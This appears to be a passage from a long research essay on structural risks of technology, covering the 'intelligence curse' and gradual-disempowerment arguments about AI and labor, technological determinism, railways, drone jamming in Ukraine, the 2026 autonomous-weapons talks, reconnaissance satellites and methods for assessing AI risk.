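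From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 worth of oil per person. Looking only at whether countries with oil had become more democratic was therefore misleading, because countries without it had moved much further toward democracy.

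The timing supports a structural explanation, because the main change in the 1970s was who received the money. But some of the gap may come from the collapse of Soviet power, because many of the new democracies after 1980 were in Eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil.

Andersen and Ross also note that the most credible version of the curse concerns countries that were already autocracies when the oil money arrived. We can infer much less from it about whether a new source of income would undermine an established democracy.

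### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could do to most countries what oil has done to some. Their argument has four premises:

1. States and companies invest in ordinary people because it pays, or because people can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI that does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people would remove the financial return.
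3. AI would also make it easier to detect and suppress a revolt.
4. In the long run, societies tend to follow such incentives.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine conclude that, unless something changes these incentives, powerful organizations will stop investing in ordinary people, who will lose their incomes and then their influence. They argue that governments will have no incentive to fund schools, even though parents may well still want human teachers. This is their answer to the common claim that lasting demand for human workers will keep some jobs safe.

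Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states differ considerably in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt, as with the ruler above who builds schools to stay in power. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

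Norway is the other well-known exception. It has a fund worth more than $300,000 per person, and Drago and Laine credit the strong democracy and capable bureaucracy it had before it found oil. But they also report that oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In the example above, a state that gets the other 70 percent from its workers still gains about 12 by spending 10 on them. Norway may therefore never have had much incentive to neglect its people, which makes it a poor test of whether good institutions can withstand that incentive.

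The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions resist change, but cite historical cases in which technology seems to have changed them anyway. Bronze weapons were very effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. They also cite a model in which states can keep only the social arrangements that let them compete with other states. A kind ruler who spends 10 on citizens and gets back 3 has less left for weapons than a rival who doesn't. Neither the historical cases nor the model shows how quickly a modern democracy would change.

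### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine are mostly concerned that AI will concentrate power among the people and organizations that control it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think those people could eventually lose their influence too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
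2. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
3. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
4. Each system affects the others, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep influence over the rest.

They conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

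Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, most of which they earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. If wages stop, companies will produce for whoever has the money instead. A company that insists on human decisions may also lose to one that lets AI decide faster. Automation can even speed up because people expect it. When people stop training for jobs they think will disappear, employers run short of skilled workers and are more inclined to buy AI.

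Kulveit and colleagues stress that states rely on human officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government with automated police would not face this risk from them. Their argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out because it needs living people to spread it. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even after it had ruined its human followers.

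Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people become richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Many people might accept the first outcome if their incomes tripled, but they would then have little power to prevent the second.

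*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But mass unemployment could cause a political backlash or a financial crisis that stops companies from building data centers. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the possibility of a backlash by arguing that companies enriched by AI will use their money to influence governments and public opinion. They have less of an answer to the possibility of a financial crisis.

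### Complement or substitute

The historical objection to these arguments is that technology has so far mostly made people better off. Over the past two centuries, machines have replaced one kind of work after another, and people have become richer, freer and better educated.

Dafoe replies that this may have happened because industrial machines complemented human labor. A factory worker produced more with a machine than without one, and later economies had even more use for educated people who were free to think and move. National power came to depend on such citizens and their support. AI could reverse the trend if it replaces more labor than it complements, and if governments can manage without their citizens' support. Dafoe adds that the adoption of farming, an earlier revolution, didn't obviously improve people's lives.

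This reply weakens the objection more than it proves the opposite. Drago and Laine themselves list two other reasons why states came to care more about people: Enlightenment ideas, and greater wealth, which made helping the poor affordable. AI would probably add to that wealth. A loss of 7 matters to a ruler with an income of 100, but hardly to one with an income of 10,000. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point.

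Economists disagree about whether AI will mainly replace labor. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many expect its effect on jobs to resemble that of earlier transitions such as the Industrial Revolution. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's standard framework, in which automation takes over some tasks while the economy creates new ones. Workers as a group do well if the new tasks appear fast enough. They have in the past, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could do the new tasks too.

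A person could still find work in that case, though perhaps not at a wage worth having. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year. An employer with that system has no reason to pay a person more than $10,000 for the same work, and that figure falls whenever AI gets cheaper. People need a wage that covers food and housing, but the price of AI can fall below that wage.

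Tax policy can affect how many workers machines replace. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* cites research finding that many tax codes favor machines over workers. Companies then automate to save on payroll even when the machines add nothing to output. A government that removed this advantage would slow only the automation that benefits society least.

### What labor-market data can show

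Labor-market data from 2026 can test only the early steps of these arguments. Drago and Laine predict that companies will cut entry-level hiring first and lay off workers later. A fall in junior hiring would fit this prediction, but high interest rates or weak demand could also cause it. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare similar companies or occupations that differ mainly in how much they use AI.

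Total employment can be misleading as well. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* cites a study of German manufacturing in which service jobs kept employment up, but younger workers suffered substantial wage losses. Rising wages can also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before full automation.

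The theory is hard to refute because both rising and falling wages fit it. If wages kept rising in occupations where AI could already do nearly every task, that would be better evidence against it, because it would suggest people were still adding something employers wanted.

Tax records are more useful than employment and wage figures for measuring how much a government depends on its people. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether state revenue begins to look more like that of oil-producing countries. If it does, researchers would still have to check separately whether governments had begun to spend less on schools or restrict people's rights.

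### Votes and ownership

People who stop working don't automatically lose their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, notes that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct aid to people who lose their jobs to automation. Pensioners are some evidence for this view. They do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. However, younger people also support pensions because they expect to retire, and there are still plenty of workers to tax.

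The evidence from oil also supports the objection. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slower change, in which elections continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. Voters could then elect a new government without changing much of what the government does. How serious this is depends on whether elected officials can still understand and overrule the systems they use.

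Governments could also spread the ownership of AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that ownership matters so much because a few people can own most of the capital, whereas labor is naturally spread out, since each person has only one brain. One proposal is universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in companies or a public investment fund.

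*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (2026) finds, in an economic model, that taxes on workers who gain from AI or on a monopolist's profits can compensate those who lose, without reducing growth. But people produce the AI in this model, so some workers remain essential. The paper doesn't address an economy that needs almost no workers.

Redistribution may also leave people dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government would have leverage over its citizens if they lived on its payments instead of funding it through taxes. Shares that people own outright are safer than a monthly payment, because a government would have to seize the shares but could reduce the payment by cutting a budget. Yet even widely owned shares wouldn't restore the government's old incentive to invest in its citizens. In the example, spending 10 on schools still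 brings in only 3, no matter who owns the machines.

*Position* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper overstates its comparison with oil states when it describes most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia as living in abject poverty, but its advice doesn't depend on that claim. Workers can still strike and withhold their skills, and governments still need their taxes. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI to support its people could fall behind countries that don't, so governments might have to agree on a minimum rate. They would be negotiating while most voters still had jobs and saw little need for the tax.

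## What the cases share and how far technology decides the outcome

In five of the six cases, a technology meant that people stood to lose more by holding back while rivals went ahead. Examples are a general who mobilized late, a trading firm with a slow link and an editor who wrote sober headlines. In the sixth case, technology that replaces labor lowers what a ruler or employer gains from investing in people, and it would do so even without a rival.

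| | Railways, 1914 | Nuclear arsenals | High-frequency trading | Engagement ranking | AI developers | Replacement of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the technology lets people do** | Move and supply huge armies quickly | Destroy a country within hours | React to prices in microseconds | Pick posts for each user | Automate skilled work, including hacking | Produce without workers |
| **What it changed** | Cost of mobilizing late | Gain from striking first | Value of a tiny lead in speed | Audience for provocative posts | Value of being ahead | Return on investing in people |
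| **Who felt the pressure** | Ministers and generals | Leaders in a crisis | Trading firms | Publishers, parties, sellers | Companies that want to be careful | Rulers and employers |
| **Harm** | World war | Nuclear war (feared) | Wider spreads, wasted spending | Less accuracy and civility | Catastrophe from weak safeguards (feared) | Loss of income and influence (feared) |
| **Misuse** | None | Not needed for the feared war | By some traders, but racing is legal | By propagandists, but honest publishers felt the pressure too | By some users, but the race doesn't depend on it | None needed, though surveillance invites it |
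| **What relieved it** | Faith in defense after 1918 | Secure second strikes | Speed bumps, in a small part of the market | New ranking formulas, for a while | Delays of a few weeks | Nothing yet |
| **Evidence** | Fair that choices narrowed, poor that railways caused the war | Clear in theory, with few crises to test it | Strong for London, rougher worldwide | Good for political posts, mixed for angry ones | Suggestive, mostly from the companies' own rules and statements | Indirect, from oil states and mass armies |

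### Where the cases differ

The pressure of 1914 built up over decades of railway construction but took effect within about ten days. Once the crisis began, nobody could write a new war plan, so any remedy had to come earlier. Trading firms, by contrast, have raced for many years, and exchanges can try out remedies while the race goes on. The pace also affects the evidence. A sudden case leaves letters and telegrams about a single episode, while a gradual one leaves years of data from a period when many other things also changed.

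Trading firms in London gained a real advantage from speed, and researchers could measure it in pounds. In 1914, generals imagined much of the advantage of attacking, and political parties on Facebook may have overestimated what they would gain from insults. Better information can reduce pressure that comes from a mistaken belief, but it doesn't help a trading firm that already knows exactly what it would lose by slowing down. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, better information makes a disaster more likely.

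Technology seldom produced the pressure by itself. Fast computers led to a race because exchanges gave the trade to whoever's message arrived first, a rule that batch auctions would change. Railways made delay dangerous for Germany because it planned to attack France immediately, and Facebook chose to count a long comment as much as 30 likes in ranking posts. Nuclear missiles come closest to creating pressure on their own, but the danger still depends on where governments put them and how many warheads each one carries.

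The problems were easiest to reduce where one organization set the rules. IEX could install a coil of fiber to delay orders, and Meta could change every publisher's incentives at once. However, such an organization often profits from the existing rules and may not want to change them. Rival states have no higher authority that could change the rules for them.

Scholars tend to study cases like these because something went wrong or seems likely to, so the cases can't show how often new technologies have harmful structural effects. They also don't show whether people could have kept the same inventions and lived by different rules, or whether competition would eventually have forced the same result.

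### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the family of claims that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's arguments, but in 2015 Allan Dafoe defended the idea and proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Some ways of combining technology with laws and habits make a state or company stronger than its competitors. Competitors that don't copy these combinations fall behind, and those that fall too far behind lose their markets or their independence. Competition thus limits how societies can develop, even if nobody chose the outcome.

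Time matters a lot in this account. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 to 3 percent a year while the other refuses it. After ten years the first economy is only about 10 percent larger, and people in the second country may well accept the difference to keep their way of life. After a century the first economy is more than two and a half times as large and can support a much bigger army.

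Japan restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries and let its weapons fall behind Europe's. It could refuse to modernize for about as long as its rivals stayed away. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy within a few decades.

Dafoe thinks determinist claims fit best at large scales and over long periods, and that choice is easier to see at smaller scales and over shorter periods. For example, one trading firm can refuse to buy a faster link, but then a faster firm gets the trades it would have won, and the market looks much the same.

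Constructivists hold that social groups decide what a technology becomes. Their best-known example is the bicycle, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker analyzed in the 1980s. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s because they were fast and dangerous, while many women and older men avoided them for the same reason. Air-filled tires were first used to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them began to win. A low bicycle with air tires then became the standard because it suited both groups. On this view, different riders might have ended up with a different bicycle.

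Dotson (2015) notes that scholars widely recognize determinism's antidemocratic slant, and examines how people's experiences and constraints lead them to see some technologies as unavoidable. This belief can help make itself true, because voters who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to oppose it. Governments may be prone to it too. Walton observes that soldiers and political leaders often regard technology as transformative. A minister who thinks so may order a new weapon before any rival has made it necessary.

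Philosophers of technology were once among the most enthusiastic believers in its power to change history, but historians worked hard to attack that idea. *Dilemmas of Determinism* attributes part of the disagreement to scale. Someone who studies one workshop over five years will find arguments and accidents, while someone who surveys five centuries will find a trend. Dafoe treats determinism and constructivism as special cases of a theory in which societies select among technologies. Armies and markets do the selecting in the determinist case, and in the constructivist case social groups select according to their tastes and interests.

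This compromise leaves determinism hard to refute, because a determinist whose prediction fails can always reply that not enough time has passed. It also does little to explain the harms that matter most here, many of which happen at small scales. Competition may have made it nearly certain that Europe's great powers would have dense railway networks by 1914, but no comparable pressure obliged Germany to plan an attack through Belgium.

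### Competition and adoption since 1820

If Dafoe's mechanism is right, states should adopt technology faster when they face stronger competition. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested this with data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

New technology usually hurts somebody, and those who stand to lose lobby against it. Governments often comply by restricting imports, granting monopolies or setting prohibitive safety standards. In the study's model, a government is more likely to give in to these lobbies when foreign threats are remote, and to override them when weakness could make it lose a war or a negotiation.

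Milner and Solstad measure adoption by the yearly growth in units per person, such as kilometers of track. They drop a technology once its use begins to decline in the country that uses it most, so a country doesn't count as backward for sending fewer telegrams after it gets telephones.

They measure competition by how evenly the world's power is spread. For each country they average its shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. The concentration of power in a given year is

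√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)],

where *s* is each country's share and *n* is the number of countries. The result is 0 if all countries are equal and 1 if one country has everything. With four countries, of which one has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.6. Milner and Solstad expect more competition when the figure is low, and they find that wars and lesser military disputes were indeed more common at such times.

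When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected rate of adoption rose by about 31 percent, from 4.26 to 5.6 percent a year. At the higher rate, the use of a technology doubles in about 12 and a half years instead of 16 and a half. None of the other factors compared, including war, civil war and the type of government, had as large an effect. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, increased the effect by about 20 percent, as one would expect if governments were acting out of fear of their rivals.

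All countries have the same concentration score in a given year, so the study's roughly 80,000 observations contain fewer than 200 separate values for concentration. The relationship between concentration and the pace of adoption remained when Milner and Solstad reduced the data to one worldwide figure per year. Concentration alone accounted for about 20 to 50 percent of the variation in that pace, depending on the measure.

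Changes in concentration also helped to predict later adoption, but adoption did not help to predict later concentration. This makes it less likely that technology drove the balance of power in the short run, though a third factor could still have caused both. Concentration jumped after major wars, for instance, when many countries were unable to buy new machines. The result held when Milner and Solstad accounted for the five years after each world war, but they acknowledge that cause and effect will always be hard to separate in data of this kind.

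Sweden's parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Private attempts to build them had also failed, and some opponents warned that trains might spread cholera. Then the Crimean War began in October 1853, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Members had known for years that trains could carry troops, so the main change was that they worried more about defense. By the early 1870s, railway construction took almost 15 percent of government revenue.

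The Swedish case supports the study's account of the motive better than it supports using the concentration of power to measure that motive. Between 1845 and 1853 the concentration of power fell by only a third of a standard deviation. By the study's estimate, a drop that size should speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The Swedes were probably reacting more to a war involving neighboring Russia than to a small shift in the world balance of power.

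The study's evidence on determinism is mainly about the pace of adoption. Sweden rejected railways for a generation and then built them, as Dafoe's account would predict. Competition appears to have influenced the timing, and politics determined that the state would pay for the main lines and plan them with defense in mind. Milner and Solstad also suggest that a few dominant powers can more easily agree to hold a technology back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

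### Jamming and drone autonomy in Ukraine

Such pressures have changed weapons within months in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports an estimate by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Fedorov is campaigning for an "Army of Robots", so he has some reason to prefer a high figure.

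A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio. If the enemy jams the radio, the pilot loses control and the drone will probably miss. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself needs no radio link, so better jamming makes these drones more attractive, even to an army that would rather keep a person in charge.

But an army can also connect the drone to its pilot by a thin fiber-optic cable, which unwinds as the drone flies and gives the enemy no signal to jam. Suppose the three kinds of drone have these prices and success rates:

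| Drone | Price | Hits without jamming | Hits with jamming | Cost per hit without jamming | Cost per hit with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, with a pilot | $500 | 40% | 10% | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Chooses its own targets | $800 | 30% | 30% | $2,667 | $2,667 |
| Cable, with a pilot | $700 | 35% | 35% | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Radio is the cheapest way to control a drone until jamming starts. After that, the best choice is still a drone flown by a person, but over a cable. Without cable, jamming would make a drone that chooses its own targets the cheapest option.

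Cable drones now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). Russia uses them too. *俄烏戰爭光纖無人機發展受矚 俄中合作增威脅【獨家】* (2026), a report from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, describes Russia cooperating on them with China, which has more than 60 percent of the world's capacity to make optical fiber. An army that lost its supply of fiber would again have a reason to want drones that choose their own targets.

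Cable also doesn't help in attacking a city hundreds of kilometers away, so Russia has adopted other solutions for that. One, which Moroziuk (2026) reports from Kyiv in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, is to put cameras and mesh networks on long-range attack drones. Each drone in a mesh network relays signals for the others, so a distant pilot can still guide one of them to a precise target.

Another solution is autonomy. Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on December 2, 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia began developing this technology in 2023, and some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia has also been sending jet-powered drones by day, although they do better at night. Analysts suspect that it is using these flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

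An autonomous guidance system may only fly a drone, without satellite navigation, to a building that an officer picked the day before, rather than choose the target itself. Activists against autonomous weapons told the Associated Press in November that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones, but the news agency added that they had not been widely rolled out (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

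Determinists can find support in the fact that jamming put the same pressure on both armies, and constructivists in the fact that engineers found at least three ways to respond. But the armies seem to have chosen among these by range, cost and reliability, and where people stayed in control, they did so largely because cable worked. That could change without any new invention, because each cable drone needs its own pilot, and an army short of trained pilots would still gain from weapons that need none.

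### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could relieve the pressure on all armies at once, as a fine on both players does in the two-player example. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin that year, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

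The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

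*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Early in the week, a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three they were gone. The countries instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, without specifying whether it would be binding, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press also describes a softened agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while granting that others might see the glass as half empty.

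Several of the states that resisted have advanced weapons industries, which fits the structural argument. Many of the treaty's supporters probably had less to give up. Bob Work's condition for adopting autonomous weapons was that adversaries do so first and gain an advantage, and this is closer to being met now that Russia has such designs. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

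The consensus rule also mattered, because under majority voting the convention would probably have started negotiations. Løvold thinks that states serious about the issue must now pursue it elsewhere, which is how the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about. Most countries joined that treaty, but Russia, China and the United States did not, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia.

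### Reconnaissance satellites

Technology can also change incentives for the better, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended looking for such benefits as well as risks. Reconnaissance satellites are a good candidate. They directly allow a government to photograph another country's bases and missile sites from orbit. This has the structural effect of making surprise attacks harder to prepare and helping a government that isn't under threat see that it isn't.

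In the late 1950s, American politicians worried that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs in August 1960, and a year later its intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had a few dozen at most. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that satellites gave both superpowers unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the lack of intelligence of the early Cold War.

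Satellites also help a government aim at an enemy's silos, which makes a first strike more tempting. Suppose a government would strike first if an enemy attack seemed 95 percent likely, and satellites lower that threshold to 80 percent. If they also lower its estimate of the chance of an attack during a typical false alarm from 30 to 5 percent, the gap between the estimate and the threshold grows from 65 points to 75, and the satellites make war less likely. That could change if better software made missiles on trucks much easier to find.

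Arms control also depended on satellites. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit both offensive missiles and missile defenses. Each would use its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's. They therefore didn't need inspectors on each other's territory, which the Soviet Union had long resisted. But silos are easier to count by satellite than the warheads inside a missile, which is one reason the agreement limited launchers and let both sides add warheads.

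It is harder to show that satellites reduced conflict in general. Early and Gartzke (2021) explain in *Spying from Space* why researchers have struggled to link any technology to patterns of war and peace. A new capability often changes the bargains governments strike, and these changes don't show up in a list of battles. For example, a state that sees it can no longer take its neighbor by surprise may quietly drop a demand it would otherwise have fought over.

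Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with data on military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Writing for the Lowy Institute, they concluded that the spread of these satellites appears to have contributed to stability and peace. But the countries that built them first also had nuclear weapons, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

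While Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, Gartzke and Early wrote that being seen does not always stop aggressors, though it has led a growing share of them to scale down their plans or think twice. Russia invaded in February 2022, after satellite photographs of its build-up had been in the news for months.

Exposing military preparations can even make a crisis worse. In July 1914, news of Russia's secret preparations alarmed the Germans, and with a satellite they would only have learned of them sooner. The superpowers of the 1960s could take such news more calmly because each was building a nuclear force that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

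## Judging structural effects in advance

Before the first reconnaissance satellites flew, engineers could test how small an object the cameras could photograph, but they could not test whether the images would calm a crisis or make it worse.

### What a test of one system can measure

In the trading example, a faster link to Chicago leaves a firm richer than before if no rival buys one, and poorer if all its rivals do. The link's measured speed is the same in both cases, so an engineer would also have to know how the other firms will respond to predict what the link will do to the market.

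Tests of AI models have the same limit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes testing models on tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability. If a model scores below the level the company has set as making misuse possible, the company can argue that the model needs no special safeguards against that misuse. The paper defines structural risks as harms that would have happened even if one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls had been different, so a test of a single system can't find them. DeepMind set these risks aside partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to create. It expects some of its technical work to help, since regulators can only require a certain behavior from models if developers know how to train it.

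Lists of AI risks do include competition. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks for a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of the database's 24 categories is "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. But the paper found that the frameworks rarely explained how human decisions and AI behavior combine to cause harm, and only 7 percent covered risks from interactions between AI systems.

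The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks and discusses competition mainly as an obstacle to managing other risks. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that develop the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to society, which could include structural effects. However, each company examines only its own models, so its assessment can miss the effects of a race among several companies.

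*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three technological disasters that organizations can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the pressures on them also affect how they carry out those processes. For example, a team facing a deadline may gradually accept test results it would once have rejected. Three disasters can show that this happens, but not how many organizations drifted the same way and recovered.

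### Models, experiments and history

A formal model can show which facts matter most. In the two-player example, much depends on the size of the bonus for being alone in front. An assessor should therefore try to estimate that bonus, but there are no sales to base the estimate on before a product exists.

Computer simulations can include many more players. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives a reason to use them: people who adapt to one another can produce results that are hard to deduce from the starting conditions. But a simulation contains only the options its programmer thought of. If the programmer of a drone warfare simulation had never heard of fiber-optic control, the simulation would have predicted too much autonomy.

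Experiments test how real people respond, and the results can surprise researchers, as when both main predictions failed in the 2026 race experiment. Experiments are less useful for predicting real payoffs, because the researchers choose the payoffs in the experiment.

History provides evidence from real decisions with high stakes. Dafoe compares AI with earlier general purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electricity, which were useful in many kinds of work and led to further inventions. These technologies tended to shift wealth and power, and people who expected to lose tended to resist them. States also tended to compete over them. Dafoe treats such comparisons as hypotheses and says the changes from AI are hard to foresee. He also notes that early versions of a technology can look harmless, as the first slow railways did.

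Assessors may do better to look for dangerous conditions than to predict particular disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) distinguishes hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, from the harm itself. Nobody in 1905 could have predicted a war in August 1914, but someone who had read Germany's secret war plan could have seen that it would leave the government very little time if Russia began to mobilize.

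### Kilian's scenario maps

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) offers a method for exploring such conditions when nobody can calculate the result. Kilian sorts structural risks by whether the structural pressure or the AI system comes first. In "antecedent structural causes", an existing pressure leads to an AI risk, as when a developer releases an untested model because a rival is about to release one. In "antecedent AI system causes", the AI changes the conditions others face, for instance by making governments doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

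Kilian's third class, "deleterious feedback loops", covers pressures that reinforce each other. For example, American distrust of China led to limits on chip exports. The limits encouraged a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, which gave both countries more reason to compete. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* had already suggested the first two classes. Kilian added the third because he thinks these interactions are often the main danger, though he admits that it can be hard to tell which pressure came first.

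To map a scenario, an analyst draws arrows between factors such as trust, military competition and accidents, and marks whether each factor increases or decreases the next. Kilian would also score countries on how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have adopted it, how well policy is keeping up, and how much people depend on it. Researchers could use the scores to set up simulations, and officials could then play through the resulting scenarios in wargames. Kilian says the measurements would be imprecise and that specific effects are unlikely to be clear in advance. He aims to help governments prepare for several possible futures.

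The maps are only as accurate as the causal claims their arrows represent. One of Kilian's examples is the claim that social media algorithms push people toward extreme content. He describes it as widely believed, but the evidence is mixed. Combining scores can also hide important differences. If one country scores 9 for military use of AI and 1 for public dependence on it, and another scores 5 for both, their averages are the same, but the first gives its neighbors more reason for alarm.

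### What 272 experts believe

Researchers can also ask experts for their judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

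| Risk | Severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity, with experts putting the chance of catastrophe at about one in six on average. The 95 percent confidence interval, 12.0 to 21.6 percent, indicates how much that average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not how accurate the experts are.

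The figure may be too high for several reasons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of the 272 rated any one risk. People who study a danger may worry about it more than others do. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The study also cites research finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but these are hard to compare with the study's figure because the tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

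The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe also combines very different events. A $100 billion loss is far more likely than a million deaths, so two experts who both answered 16 percent may have been thinking of different events. Waiting until 2030 won't settle whether they were right, because if the true chance is one in six, there is still a five in six chance of no catastrophe.

In the last column, safeguards cut the risk from competition by more than half. But the experts had to assume that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The main difficulty with competition is getting rivals to make those efforts, so the reduction doesn't show that competition is unusually easy to manage.

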